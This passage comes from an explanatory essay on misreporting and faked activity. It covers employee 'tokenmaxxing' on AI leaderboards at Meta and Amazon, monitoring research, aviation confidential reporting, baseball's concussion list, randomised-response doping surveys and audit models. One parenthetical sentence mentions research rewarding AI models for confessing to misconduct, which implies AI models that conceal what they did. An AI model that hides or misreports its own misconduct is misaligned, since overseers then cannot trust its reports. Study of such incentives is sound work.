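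A Norfolk detective's case is harder to classify. She kept her laptop from locking on three dates in 2025, once with a bottle of nail varnish, while she revised for a sergeant's exam and did other work. HR Grapevine's *Police worker 'key-jammed' laptop with nail varnish bottle* (2026) describes her as wanting to avoid "going off green". Her force ruled that this was misconduct, but an idle timer would have counted even the work she did during that time as inactivity.

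### The AI leaderboards at Meta and Amazon

In 2026 employees at several large technology companies inflated a newer measure of activity, their use of AI. The companies counted tokens, the chunks of text that a language model processes, each about four characters long. One short question uses about 30 tokens, while an AI agent working unattended through a large body of code for hours can use many millions.

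A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude models. It drew on data about more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that total use passed 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per employee. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average. Those tokens would have cost more than $1.4 million at the list price of the cheapest option for the Claude model Munis considered.

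Some Meta employees left agents running for hours to raise their totals. In *'Tokenmaxxing' as a weird new trend*, engineers there told Gergely that people at the top of the company's leaderboard were producing throwaway work, and that anyone who read their prompts could see it. An engineer at Microsoft, which had a similar leaderboard, described asking the AI questions that the documentation already answered and having it build features that nobody intended to use. The engineer, a fairly new employee, worried about looking like someone who "uses too little AI".

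Salesforce set a minimum instead of a ranking. Its engineers could see a target for their own spending on two AI coding tools, at one point $100 for one and $70 for the other, and could look up what any colleague had spent. Many worked out the average and aimed slightly above it. If every member of a team aims for 5% above last month's average, the team will be spending 80% more after a year, even if its work hasn't changed.

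Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week, and began tracking tokens on internal leaderboards. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* summarises a *Financial Times* report that staff were using MeshClaw, an in-house tool that creates AI agents, to increase their totals with unnecessary tasks. Amazon had told employees that the totals would not count in performance reviews, but Roytburg (2026), in *'That doesn't sound very healthy'*, reports that several suspected managers were watching, and one spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools.

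They had some reason for suspicion. In 404 Media's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard after employees cheated*, one employee described cheating after management had complained that they weren't using AI enough. Even if a promise about formal reviews is true, a manager who has seen an employee's low number may remember it when deciding whom to promote. Meta's message was more direct, though it wasn't about tokens. Its head of personnel had told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January the company changed its reviews so that the highest performers could earn bonuses of 200% or more. Employees could still guess that a high token total might help them.

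Both leaderboards closed within months. Claudeonomics closed in April, two days after the news site The Information revealed it. According to a notice on the page, the reason was that its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee who built it had taken it down without being asked. Meta still had a separate, official dashboard for software engineers.

Amazon closed its leaderboard, KiroRank, on 29 May. It announced internally that KiroRank had done its job of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees suspected that the real reasons were cheating and cost. In a statement quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, a spokesperson said that employees had created KiroRank as a trial and that it was never an approved tool. The spokesperson added that Amazon doesn't track AI use to measure performance, although it does monitor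 tokens to understand costs. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon replaced the ranking with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships.

This is an unusually clear case of Goodhart's law, but the leaderboards may have partly succeeded if their aim was to get reluctant developers to try the tools. One long-serving Meta engineer suspected that the company wanted more recorded use of AI so that it could train its own coding models on it. Jake Paul, an analyst at the research firm Kyle and Co quoted by SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, distinguished between asking whether people use AI at all, which measures adoption, and counting their tokens per quarter, which treats use as performance. A crude count can measure adoption reasonably well, but it doesn't show who is good at their job.

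Token inflation also costs the employer money directly. An employee who jams a key to fake typing wastes the hours they aren't working, but an agent building an unwanted program adds a bill for tokens, even if the employee is working well on something else.

### Whether monitoring improves work

Employers could reasonably put up with some faking if monitoring made everyone else work better. On average, it doesn't seem to. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction*, combined results from 70 separate samples. Before collecting the data they had predicted that monitored employees would perform better, because monitoring makes it harder to loaf unnoticed. They found these average correlations, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

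| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Counterproductive behaviour, such as deliberately working slowly | 0.09 |

All four correlations are small. A correlation of 0.11 means monitoring accounts for about 1% of the variation in stress, so these results don't show that tracking software makes most people miserable. But the first row is disappointing for a company that bought the software to raise output.

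A second research group, Ravid, White and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*. They found no performance gain from monitoring without an explicit purpose, and better attitudes among workers whose employers monitored them openly and less invasively. The version published in 2022 covered more than 23,000 people. Scientific American reports that it found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, and that every type of monitoring tended to increase stress. Ravid attributes the lack of improvement partly to workarounds, such as tapping a key now and then while reading a book at lunch.

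An average of zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. König (2024), in *Electronic Monitoring at Work*, a review of the field, suggests that the correlations may be small because monitoring has several offsetting effects. It might stop one employee from watching films in the afternoon and lead another to spend it looking busy. The average also mixes very different settings. Siegel and colleagues mention an experiment in which students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and note that many of the field studies took place in call centres, where the work is highly standardised.

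What an employer measures may matter more than whether it monitors at all. *The Invisible Eye* reports that call-centre employees handled calls better when they were assessed more often. Siegel and colleagues also cite a study in which airline captains used less fuel when their airline monitored their consumption, particularly when they had a target to meet. Workers cannot easily fake a good phone call or hide how much fuel an aircraft burned. Neither result is much evidence for counting keystrokes, which workers can easily produce without doing the work.

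The way an employer explains monitoring matters too. In a 2024 study of remote workers on the freelance site Upwork, described by Scientific American, top performers could switch off their monitoring software. Their productivity fell by nearly 20% when they got no explanation, but it didn't fall when they were told they had earned the privilege through good work. This suggests that the software had been helping productivity, and that a manager could get the same benefit by acknowledging good work.

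### When monitoring encourages rule-breaking

Monitoring may correlate with counterproductive behaviour because it causes misbehaviour, or because employers watch more closely where staff already misbehave. Thiel and colleagues (2022) tried to separate cause from effect in two studies, summarised in downes.ca's *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*. In a survey, monitored employees were more likely to say they did things like steal equipment and work slowly on purpose. In an experiment, the researchers told only some participants that they were under surveillance, then gave everyone a chance to cheat on a test. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more.

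Thiel and colleagues explain the effect by proposing that monitored people feel less responsible for their own conduct, as though keeping them honest were now the job of whoever is watching. The effect was weaker among people who felt their employer treated them fairly.

In the inequality, monitoring raises d, the chance of discovery, but it may also lower c, a person's dislike of cheating. Suppose L is 10 and F is 5, and a new tracker raises d from 0.1 to 0.2. The expected punishment for faking rises from 1.5 to 3. If being tracked also makes an employee mind cheating less, so that her c falls by 2, faking becomes more attractive than it was before the tracker. Cheating on a test in an experiment is quite different from running a mouse mover for a year, so the size of this effect in an office is unknown. Still, an employer who responds to fake activity with more tracking could make the problem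 worse.

Who can see the data also affects how people react. FAU's *How social context can change perceptions of electronic performance monitoring* (2025) describes a study in which 886 people read about imaginary workplaces. They expected to be more anxious about being judged, and were less willing to accept monitoring, when managers could see the data. Although the jobs were hypothetical, these answers fit the doubts at Amazon, where both colleagues and managers could see a leaderboard.

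### Workers who hide good work

Workers who fake activity may still be doing good work. For *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China whose assembly lines were in plain view so that managers could see problems early. He placed several students on the lines as ordinary workers. They found that their colleagues had worked out quicker ways to assemble phones but went back to the official method when a manager approached, because explaining the improvement would have taken time and might have got them into trouble.

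Bernstein then ran a field experiment. He had curtains put up to hide some randomly chosen lines from the rest of the factory floor, and compared them with lines that stayed open. Output on the curtained lines rose by 10 to 15 percent. The workers could use their shortcuts all day, try new ones and show them to each other.

Managers walking the floor had been getting false information, as coaches do when athletes misreport their wellness, but these workers were hiding a faster way of working. A manager who watched carefully would have concluded that everyone followed the official method and that the line could go no faster.

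The experiment involved only a few lines in one factory, and the curtains also reduced distractions, so the shortcuts may not explain the whole gain. The curtains stopped managers from watching how people worked, but the factory still counted finished phones and defects, which is how Bernstein knew that output had risen. The experiment therefore doesn't show that measurement is harmful. An office would make a similar change if it replaced keystroke counts with a record of finished work, provided it could define "finished".

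### Three motives and what to do about each

People fake activity because they want to avoid work, because the software scores their real work as idleness, or because they must hit a target that they and perhaps their managers think is pointless. The log looks the same in every case, so an employer that relies on the log alone will often respond wrongly.

Employers usually have shirking in mind, and the detective in Durham seems to fit that case. It is reasonable to discipline shirkers and to make discovery more likely. But an employer that only gets better at spotting jammed keys will push shirkers towards subtler gadgets. It is more useful to ask how someone could do nothing for 45 hours without a colleague or supervisor noticing that the work was missing. Greater Manchester Police's decision to speak to line managers as well as key-jammers therefore makes sense, because a manager who knows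 what each person should finish each week can notice missing work without tracking mouse movements.

When an employee fakes activity because the software undercounts her real work, the company should fix the scoring. The worker in this section's opening example, who spent half her day on the phone, did as much as anyone, but the software flagged her. Disciplining her for buying a mouse mover would punish her for correcting the company's mistake, though she did it dishonestly. It would also teach her colleagues to avoid phone calls and paper. The company could count calls as activity, stop scoring jobs that involve a lot of reading or talking, or let employees explain their idle time. The last option is cheap, but it relies on self-reports again, with the same temptations to misreport as the wellness form.

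An employer that has set an empty target should drop it or replace it with a measure of something it wants. When engineers across a company waste tokens to stay above a minimum, dismissing a few of them won't help, because the rest still face the same minimum. Amazon's move to counting code that ships is an improvement, although developers could presumably game that too by splitting one change into five small ones.

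Shopify, a Canadian company that runs software for online shops, kept its token count but changed how it uses it. Its head of engineering told Gergely that the company had renamed its leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and that it cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm that they meant it. He also asks the heaviest users what they are building, so a person judges their answers. Someone who had spent $1,000 on nothing would find that conversation embarrassing.

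Employees can also have mixed motives, as the detective in Norfolk did, and they have little reason to admit them. An employer could learn more by suspending the activity score for a randomly chosen group of teams for two months while measuring finished work in every team. If finished work holds steady in those teams while recorded activity falls, much of the activity was for show and the score was achieving little. If finished work falls too, the score was probably keeping some shirkers at work. The test requires a measure of finished work that employees can't easily fake, and a company that has one may not need to count keystrokes.

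## Making an honest report cheaper: protection, confidentiality and smaller penalties

The footballer in the second section hides her headache because she would lose 10 by reporting it but only 8 on average by hiding it. Her club could change her mind by lowering L, her loss once the staff know, to 7.5 or below.

Alternatively, the club could reduce the consequences only for players who come forward and keep them in full for those it catches. A player who hides would still lose 8, so the club would only need to bring the loss from reporting down to 8. If the club were lenient with everyone, it would have to reduce the consequences further, because players would also lose less by getting caught.

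### How big the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell asked how much less an offender should pay for confessing in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In their model, an authority examines people at random and fines anyone it finds has done something harmful. An offender who confesses first pays a smaller sum and isn't examined. She will confess if that sum is no more than the full fine multiplied by the chance that the authority catches her if she stays silent.

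Suppose inspectors visit 10% of 1,000 factories each year, and the fine for dumping waste is 1,000. The expected fine is 100, so the 200 factories that save more than 100 by dumping do it. If the authority charges 100 to any factory that confesses, those 200 lose nothing on average by confessing. Inspectors then visit 10% of the other 800, which takes 80 visits instead of 100. Dumping still costs a factory 100 on average, so it is no more attractive than before.

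If the authority charges only 40 for a confession, every factory that saves between 40 and 100 will start dumping too. If the discount is too small, no one confesses, and Kaplow and Shavell thought this was the more common mistake. With a 10% chance of detection, the right discount is 90%, but they observed that real discounts were often modest even when offenders had a fair chance of escaping punishment.

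The danger of being too generous depends on whether people choose the thing they are reporting. Nobody gets concussed because reporting a concussion has become cheap, so a club can cut L for head injuries without causing more of them. Tiredness is different, since a player who dreads a hard session may claim to be exhausted if the claim costs her nothing. An employer with a permanent amnesty for mouse movers would also make it safer to buy one. (Researchers have tried rewarding AI models for confessing to misconduct, which a later section covers.)

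Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why some people stay silent even when the discount is right on average. They may underestimate the chance of detection or the penalty, or not realise they have done anything reportable. Others know they are unusually hard to catch. If the footballer is sure that nobody could detect her headache, her d is 0 and hiding it leaves her only 5 worse off, so she does better to hide it than to report it and be 7.5 worse off. A teammate with a visible limp might still report on those terms.

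### Aviation reports in Denmark and the Netherlands

In 1997 Denmark's civil aviation authority had to reveal the contents of its incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. As a result, aircraft operators complained, accident investigators stopped giving the authority supplementary information, and it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996, according to its director of quality and analysis (Christensen, 2007, *Learning from Incidents*).

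The authority began talks with the transport ministry that year, and in 2001 parliament unanimously changed the law. The new law made it illegal to fail to report an incident or to disclose somebody else's report, and it barred the state from prosecuting people on the basis of reports they had filed themselves. Denmark explained the system to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, in a paper published as ICAO's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003).

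Pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75%, and air traffic controllers began reporting many incidents of a kind that had previously gone unreported. In 2002, when Denmark had a little over 6,000 licence holders, the authority received 3,617 reports, about 69% of them operational and 24% about air traffic. Reporting continued, and Christensen gives an average of about 3,700 reports a year up to March 2007.

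Part of the 75% rise may have been a recovery from the damage of 1997. If pilots' reports had halved along with the rest and stayed at that level until 2001, a 75% rise would have brought them back to only about 88% of their 1996 level. The law also lowered L in the inequality, through immunity and secrecy, at the same time as it raised F by making silence illegal, and nobody can tell from the totals how much each change contributed.

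The fall in 1998 is better evidence about confidentiality, because the main change was that outsiders could read the reports. Reporting also fell in the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta Air Lines crew at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport abandoned a take-off in poor visibility after seeing a Boeing 747 under tow across the runway. Prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but didn't punish them. Moxon reports in Flight International that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports. The head of the Dutch air traffic service said, "We are still suffering because of it."

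Since the three controllers received no punishment, the prospect of a trial was apparently enough to deter their colleagues from reporting. Both the Danish and Dutch figures come from officials who wanted legal protection for reporters, and neither figure has a comparison group. But reports fell by half in both countries soon after reporters had new reason to fear exposure or a trial, and it is hard to think of another explanation that fits both declines.

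### Sending the report to someone who can't punish

Danish pilots send their reports to the authority that regulates them, so they have to trust it to obey the law. The United States avoids this by having pilots send their reports to a different organisation.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Investigators discovered that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

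The FAA wanted a national reporting system but realised that pilots wouldn't confide in the body that could suspend their licences. NASA's *ASRS*, an account of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, explains that the FAA therefore asked NASA, which did research and had no power to punish anyone, to run it. The system has operated since April 1976, and the FAA pays most of the cost.

A reporter writes her name and contact details on a strip attached to the form so that NASA's analysts can call her with questions. They then send the strip back without keeping a copy, and delete anything else that might identify her or others she mentions, according to an FAA circular. The report starts out confidential and becomes anonymous, so analysts can ask what happened while she still remembers, and nobody can later get her name from their files.

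The FAA also gives her a reason to file. It may learn about her mistake another way, for example from radar. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains that the FAA may still find that she broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if she can prove that she filed a report within ten days. Suppose we rate the harm of a suspension to her as 10, and the FAA has a 20% chance of noticing the mistake. The expected harm of staying silent is then 2, while filing a report takes her a few minutes. Unlike the footballer, she is better off reporting even if she has no scruples.

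The protection has limits, which address Kaplow and Shavell's worry that leniency for people who report themselves could become a licence to break the rules. The mistake must be inadvertent, so a pilot who deliberately flies low over a friend's house can't escape a penalty by reporting it. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that show a pilot to be unqualified or incompetent, and it isn't available to anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. NASA forwards reports of accidents, and of crimes such as drug running, to the relevant agency with the reporter's name still attached.

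According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the system now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots. NASA sent out 36 safety alerts that month, 13 of them about airports.

Many airlines run their own reporting programmes, in which the FAA gives pilots limited immunity. Most of these programmes share their data with the national system. NASA warns that staff may be less frank with their own company, and that a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad.

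### Whether more reports mean more honesty

Reports increase when more things go wrong, and also when people report a larger share of them. Suppose a hospital ward has 100 drug errors in a year and its nurses report 30% of them, which gives 30 reports. The next year, a new manager tightens procedures and makes nurses less afraid of blame. The ward has 60 errors and nurses report 80% of them, which gives 48 reports. The number of reports has risen by 60% even though errors have fallen by 40%.

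Edmondson (1996) came across this problem by accident in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She compared eight units in two American teaching hospitals, expecting to find fewer drug errors where nurses had better leaders and got on better with one another. Over six months, trained investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The rates they found ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days and were higher in the better-led units, with a correlation of 0.74 between the error rate and nurses' ratings of their manager's coaching.

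Edmondson suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to admit mistakes. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, apart from one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

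The correlation with coaching also differed by how the investigators found the errors. It was 0.79 for errors that came to light only through voluntary reports, and 0.31 for those that also showed up in a chart review, which depends less on anyone's willingness to speak. This is what one would expect if good managers encouraged reporting but had little effect on the errors themselves. With only eight units, though, the gap could easily be chance. Edmondson acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors that investigators detected.

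American air traffic controllers filed far more reports soon after they gained a non-punitive programme of their own. Between 2001 and 2011, they never sent more than 1,689 reports a year directly to NASA's system, but *Voluntary Revelations* (Rosenkrans, 2012) describes how NASA received 8,474 through the new programme in 2010. Greater willingness to report is a much likelier explanation than a fivefold increase in carelessness in so short a time. However, the programme may have attracted reports by being more convenient or better known, as well as safer for controllers to use.

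Smaller changes in the number of reports are much harder to interpret, and organisations tend to choose the flattering interpretation. When reports to NASA's system surged in 2023, the agency took it as evidence of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports from charter operators fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* called the fall an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, though it promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". Either organisation may be right, but the count can't serve as a test if both a rise and a fall are treated as good news. The foundation's *ACSF ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) is more careful, concluding that reports can show where risk is concentrated but not how much it has changed.

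A second count can help show whether a fall in reports reflects a fall in incidents. After Danish reports revealed many near-intrusions onto runways, the aviation authority ran a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures show 52 runway intrusions by private aircraft in 2003 and only 9 in 2006. Pilots might have tired of reporting them, but Danish aviation as a whole still averaged about 3,700 reports a year, which makes a real improvement more likely but doesn't prove it.

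### Baseball's seven-day concussion list

In 2011, Major League Baseball tried to make it easier to report concussions honestly. Until then, a team could replace an injured player only by putting him on a list that kept him out for at least 15 days. Baseball-Reference's *Concussion list* says that teams were sometimes reluctant to lose a player for that long over a concussion, which might clear up in a few days. A player who stayed on the active roster could come under pressure to play. Players also had reason to keep quiet, because they feared losing their roster spots.

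The new list was only for concussion and had a minimum stay of seven days. MLB's *7-day Injured List* explains that the league wanted to stop players from returning too early while letting those who passed their tests come back sooner. A player who still has symptoms after seven days stays out.

Peterson, Tjong and colleagues, in *Concussion Incidence and Impact on Player Performance in Major League Baseball Players*, searched public records for players whose teams had put them on an injury list with a concussion. The last two columns of this table follow from their figures:

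| Seasons | Concussions | Average days missed | Concussions per season | Days missed per season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | 32 | 33.7 | 3.2 | about 108 |
| 2011–2018 | 110 | 18.9 | 13.8 | about 260 |

Teams recorded concussions more than four times as often after the change. The average absence fell by almost half, yet the total time that concussed players spent recovering more than doubled. (The totals are rough, because the averages leave out players who didn't return in the same season.)

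These figures fit the idea that players and teams had previously kept quiet about milder cases. If the 3.2 concussions a season that teams used to record still kept players out for an average of 33.7 days, the extra ones must have kept them out for about 14 days on average. Under the old rule, many of those players would have had to sit out longer than they needed to.

The fall in the average is weak evidence by itself, because a shorter minimum would have reduced it even if the same players had reported the same injuries. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since Chatha, Al-Mansoori and colleagues (2019) found a smaller one, from 38.8 days to 29.2, in *Impact of the 7-Day Disabled List Rule Change on Economics and Performance*.

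More honest reporting is only one possible cause of the rise in recorded concussions. When the league introduced the list, it also required baseline tests before the season, a standard examination after a suspected concussion and a neurological check before a player returned. Better examinations would have found more concussions even if players were no more willing to admit symptoms.

People across sport were also paying more attention to head injuries. *Concussion rates and effects on player performance in Major League Baseball players* (Sabesan, Prey and colleagues, 2018) found that baseball's concussion numbers were already climbing before the new list, from a low of 4 in 2005. Ice hockey had a similar increase without such a list. *Bodychecking Rules and Concussion in Elite Hockey* counts 44 confirmed concussions in the National Hockey League in 2009–10, 65 the next season and 84 the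 season after. American football's concussion numbers had been rising since 2009, when its league introduced a concussion protocol, according to *Temporal trends in incidence of time-loss injuries*.

Teams may also have changed which concussions they recorded. Peterson and colleagues point out that a team doesn't have to put a concussed player on the list. Before 2011, a player could have told his team doctor everything and then rested on the bench for a few days without appearing in the public record. The shorter minimum stay made it cheaper for the team to list him, whether or not it made him more honest. Chatha and colleagues estimate that the average annual cost to teams per listed player fell from $1.1 million to $565,000.

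A real increase in head injuries seems the least likely explanation. In 2014 the league restricted collisions between runners and catchers at home plate, and *Association between a rule change to reduce home plate collisions (2019)* found no major-league concussions from such collisions afterwards. Recorded concussions were much higher after 2011 even though the league had removed one cause of them for half of that period.

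The list probably led teams to rest more players with concussions, which matters most medically. We don't know how many of those players would have hidden their symptoms under the old rule. To find out, the league could have surveyed players anonymously before and after the change, or introduced the shorter list for half the teams first.

### What immunity can't do for an injured player

A pilot who drifted off her altitude yesterday has already corrected the error by the time she reports it. The regulator wants to know why it happened, and it is usually safe to take no action against her. Immunity for reports like hers can bring L close to zero.

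A player who reports a concussion still has it, so the report is useful only if staff take her out of the match. A promise of immunity can't change that. The club can only reduce the other consequences, such as lost pay, a lost place in the team or a coach's irritation.

That may still be enough. In the second section, L was 4 for an established starter and 10 for the less secure player, so the fear of losing her place accounts for 6 of her 10. Her club needs to remove only 2.5 of those 6 to bring her L down to 7.5. It might guarantee that she returns to the squad once she is fit, or pay her the match bonus she would have earned.

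But the player has to believe the promise. A coach may sincerely intend to give her place back, then change plans because her replacement has scored twice. Pay is easier to guarantee because a club can write it into a contract. Amazon's employees doubted even the much simpler assurance that nobody would use their token counts against them.

Confidentiality is also harder to offer, because a doctor can keep the details of an injury from the coach but can't hide the player's absence. In baseball, anyone can see what is wrong with a player from the name of the list he is placed on.

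American pilots send NASA thousands of accounts of their own mistakes every month, yet more than a quarter of the pilots in Hoffman's survey had misrepresented or withheld health information, even though the FAA oversees both kinds of reporting. NASA can remove the name from a report about a missed clearance without losing anything useful, but the FAA can do little with a report of severe depression unless it knows which pilot to keep from flying. To encourage honest health reports, the FAA has to reduce the losses that come with disclosure, for example by shortening the months that pilots wait for a decision.

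### Asking without learning who did it

As an earlier section described, soldiers admitted to far more symptoms on an anonymous form than on one that went into their records. Anonymity removes most of the risk of answering honestly, but respondents have to trust that nobody can trace the form to them. A player in a sports squad of 25 may suspect that her age and position will identify her.

Randomised response protects a respondent even if somebody else sees her answer. Suppose a league asks 1,000 players whether they hid a concussion last season. Each player flips a coin where nobody else can see it. If it lands heads, she answers yes regardless of the truth, and if it lands tails, she answers honestly.

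About 500 players will get heads and say yes. If 620 say yes in total, the other 120 must come from the 500 or so who got tails, so the league can estimate that 120/500, or 24%, of players hid a concussion without learning which ones. At that rate, about 240 of the 1,000 players hid one. All 240 say yes, and so do 380 who hid nothing. The chance that a player who says yes hid a concussion is therefore about 39%, which is higher than 24% but still too low to punish her fairly.

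The protection makes the estimate less precise. The margin of error on the 24% is about 6 percentage points either way, compared with less than 3 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The league would need about five times as many players to match that precision. For a club with 25 players, the margin would be nearly 40 points, which makes the method useless at that size.

People also have to follow the instructions. A player who has never hidden a concussion may not like saying yes just because a coin landed heads. If 50 such players said no instead, the estimate would drop from 24% to 14%.

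*A Comparison of the Cheater Detection and the Unrelated Question Models* describes the statistician Warner's original randomised response design, in which a device such as a hidden die decides whether a person responds to "I have used doping substances" or to the opposite statement. A fair coin wouldn't work, because about half the answers would be "true" however many people had doped.

Researchers used a third version at two competitions in 2011, the World Championships in Athletics in South Korea and the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar. According to the appendix to *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys (2017)*, athletes took a tablet computer and thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If that birthday fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question about birth dates. Otherwise they answered a question about whether they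 had doped in the past year. Only the athlete knew which question she was answering, and she never had to say anything untrue.

About 93% of the athletes approached agreed to take part, giving 1,202 usable responses in South Korea and 965 at the Pan-Arab Games in Qatar, where about 55% answered yes. Roughly a third of athletes would have had the harmless question, and if half of them said yes, they account for about 17 of the 55 percentage points. The other 38 come from the two thirds who had the doping question, which puts the doping rate at about 57%.

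*Erythropoiesis-Targeted Doping in Sports* sets the survey's estimates beside the results of biological tests at the same events:

| | Survey estimate of doping in the past year | Positive tests |
|---|---|---|
| World Championships | 43.6% | 0.5% |
| Pan-Arab Games | 57.1% | 3.6% |

The two columns measure different things, because a test may miss a drug an athlete took months earlier. Even so, the gap between them suggests that positive tests identify only a small fraction of athletes who dope.

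The survey figures could be too high or too low. Researchers often treat higher estimates as more accurate, on the grounds that few people falsely confess to something shameful, and *Refinement of the extended crosswise model with a number sequence randomizer* cites a meta-analysis that found randomised response more valid than direct questions on sensitive subjects. But an athlete who taps a button without reading can "confess" by accident, and with this design, random answers pull the estimate towards 50%. If 30% of athletes at the World Championships had answered at random, the true rate would be about 41% instead of 43.6%. For the true rate to be as low as 10%, more than 80% would have had to answer at random. Dopers who lied despite the protection would lower the estimate.

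Athletes at both events also answered a survey that used another indirect method, which mixes a sensitive statement with harmless ones and asks people only how many of the statements are true of them. *Hidden figures* (Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues, 2022) re-examined the original estimates using further evidence, and *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes* (Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues, 2023) compared the results of the two methods.

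A survey of this kind could also help a league that can't count the concussions its monitor misses. If players reported how many concussions they had hidden, the league could estimate the monitor's sensitivity and see whether it improved after a change such as baseball's. The team doctor would still not know which players to examine.

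## Checking reports: random audits and independent checkers

A club can also discourage concealment by making it riskier. The second section's inequality, rearranged, shows how likely discovery has to be before honesty pays. For the footballer there, with L = 10, a penalty of F = 5 and other costs of h + c = 5, the club needs

d ≥ (L − h − c) / (L + F) = 5/15

or a one-in-three chance of discovery.

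An audit checks a sample of reports against independent evidence. Suppose a doctor examines a random share of the players who say they feel fine. d is that share multiplied by the chance that the doctor recognises a hidden concussion. To deter the footballer, a doctor who recognises 80% of hidden concussions would have to examine about 42% of these players, or about ten in a squad of 25. If the doctor recognises only 30%, even examining everyone wouldn't deter the footballer.

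A club that protects honest players needs fewer checks. If it lowers L from 10 to 8 by promising to keep her place open, the required chance of discovery falls to 3/13, or 23%.

### What a harsher penalty does to honest players

Raising F looks cheaper than hiring doctors, because a bigger penalty deters the same player with fewer checks. But doctors make mistakes. Suppose they catch every player who hides a headache, but also wrongly accuse 2% of the honest players they examine, each of whom then loses L + F:

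| Penalty F | Share of players to examine | Honest players wrongly punished, per 1,000 | Loss to each of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 6.7 | 15 |
| 15 | 20% | 4 | 25 |
| 40 | 10% | 2 | 50 |
| 90 | 5% | 1 | 100 |

The total loss to honest players is 100 in every row. The harsher penalty takes less of the doctors' time but concentrates the loss on fewer people, and ending one career by mistake is arguably worse than making seven players miss a match or two.

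The 2% is also optimistic for concussion, because a doctor can establish that a player was concussed but not that the player knew it. Among athletes who told Kerr and colleagues they hadn't reported a concussion, about 70% said they hadn't known it was one. A club that fined everyone it caught would therefore fine many players who didn't know they were concussed.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti study this trade-off for a lender that decides both how to score applicants and how often to check each claim they make. In their example, an applicant can reach the required score by earning a credential, which costs her 0.6, inflating her income, which costs 0.3, or inventing assets, which costs 0.2. Being caught faking leaves her 2 worse off than being accepted. When the lender checks 5% of claims, the risk of being caught adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so she invents assets. When it checks 40%,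 the risk adds 0.8, so she earns the credential.

The lender has to check both income and assets. If it checked only assets, the borrower would inflate her income, just as athletes could deliberately underperform on their baseline tests if a club audited only the morning form. Besides deterring false reports, checking an item lets the lender keep using it at closer to full weight, instead of discounting it to allow for exaggeration.

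Ebrahimi and Franceschetti then allow for false accusations. Suppose 60% of applicants are qualified, the rest will fake unless the lender checks at least 40% of claims, and a check is a tenth as likely to flag an honest applicant as a faker. Their formula gives these shares of correct decisions:

| Claims checked | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Just under 40% | 74% |
| 40% | 98% |
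| All | 94% |

Once checks have deterred every faker, further checks can only harm honest people. The jump at 40% is sudden because all the fakers in this version of the model fear being caught equally. When people differ in how much they fear being caught, the same paper finds that the best uniform audit rate usually stops short of deterring everyone, because the extra checks needed to deter the last few fakers would do more harm than good.

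The lender and the public also disagree about how to deter misreporting. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers few checks and the harshest penalty the law allows. Anyone who weighs that harm, and thinks it grows faster than the penalty, would choose more checks and milder penalties. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* that larger penalties can only help, but in their model an audit never punishes an honest report.

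The lender's model assumes that each person applies once, that the lender announces its audit rates and keeps to them, and that the lender knows how the temptation to fake varies across applicants. A club, by contrast, sees the same players every morning, and the players may have a poor idea of how often anyone checks.

### Call-centre workers who thought the checks had stopped

In 1994 an American telephone fundraising company tested how its employees responded to the checks they thought they faced. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analyses the results. Callers asked people to donate to charities and earned a bonus for exceeding a target number of pledges. The company paid them before the donations arrived, so a caller could earn more by inventing pledges.

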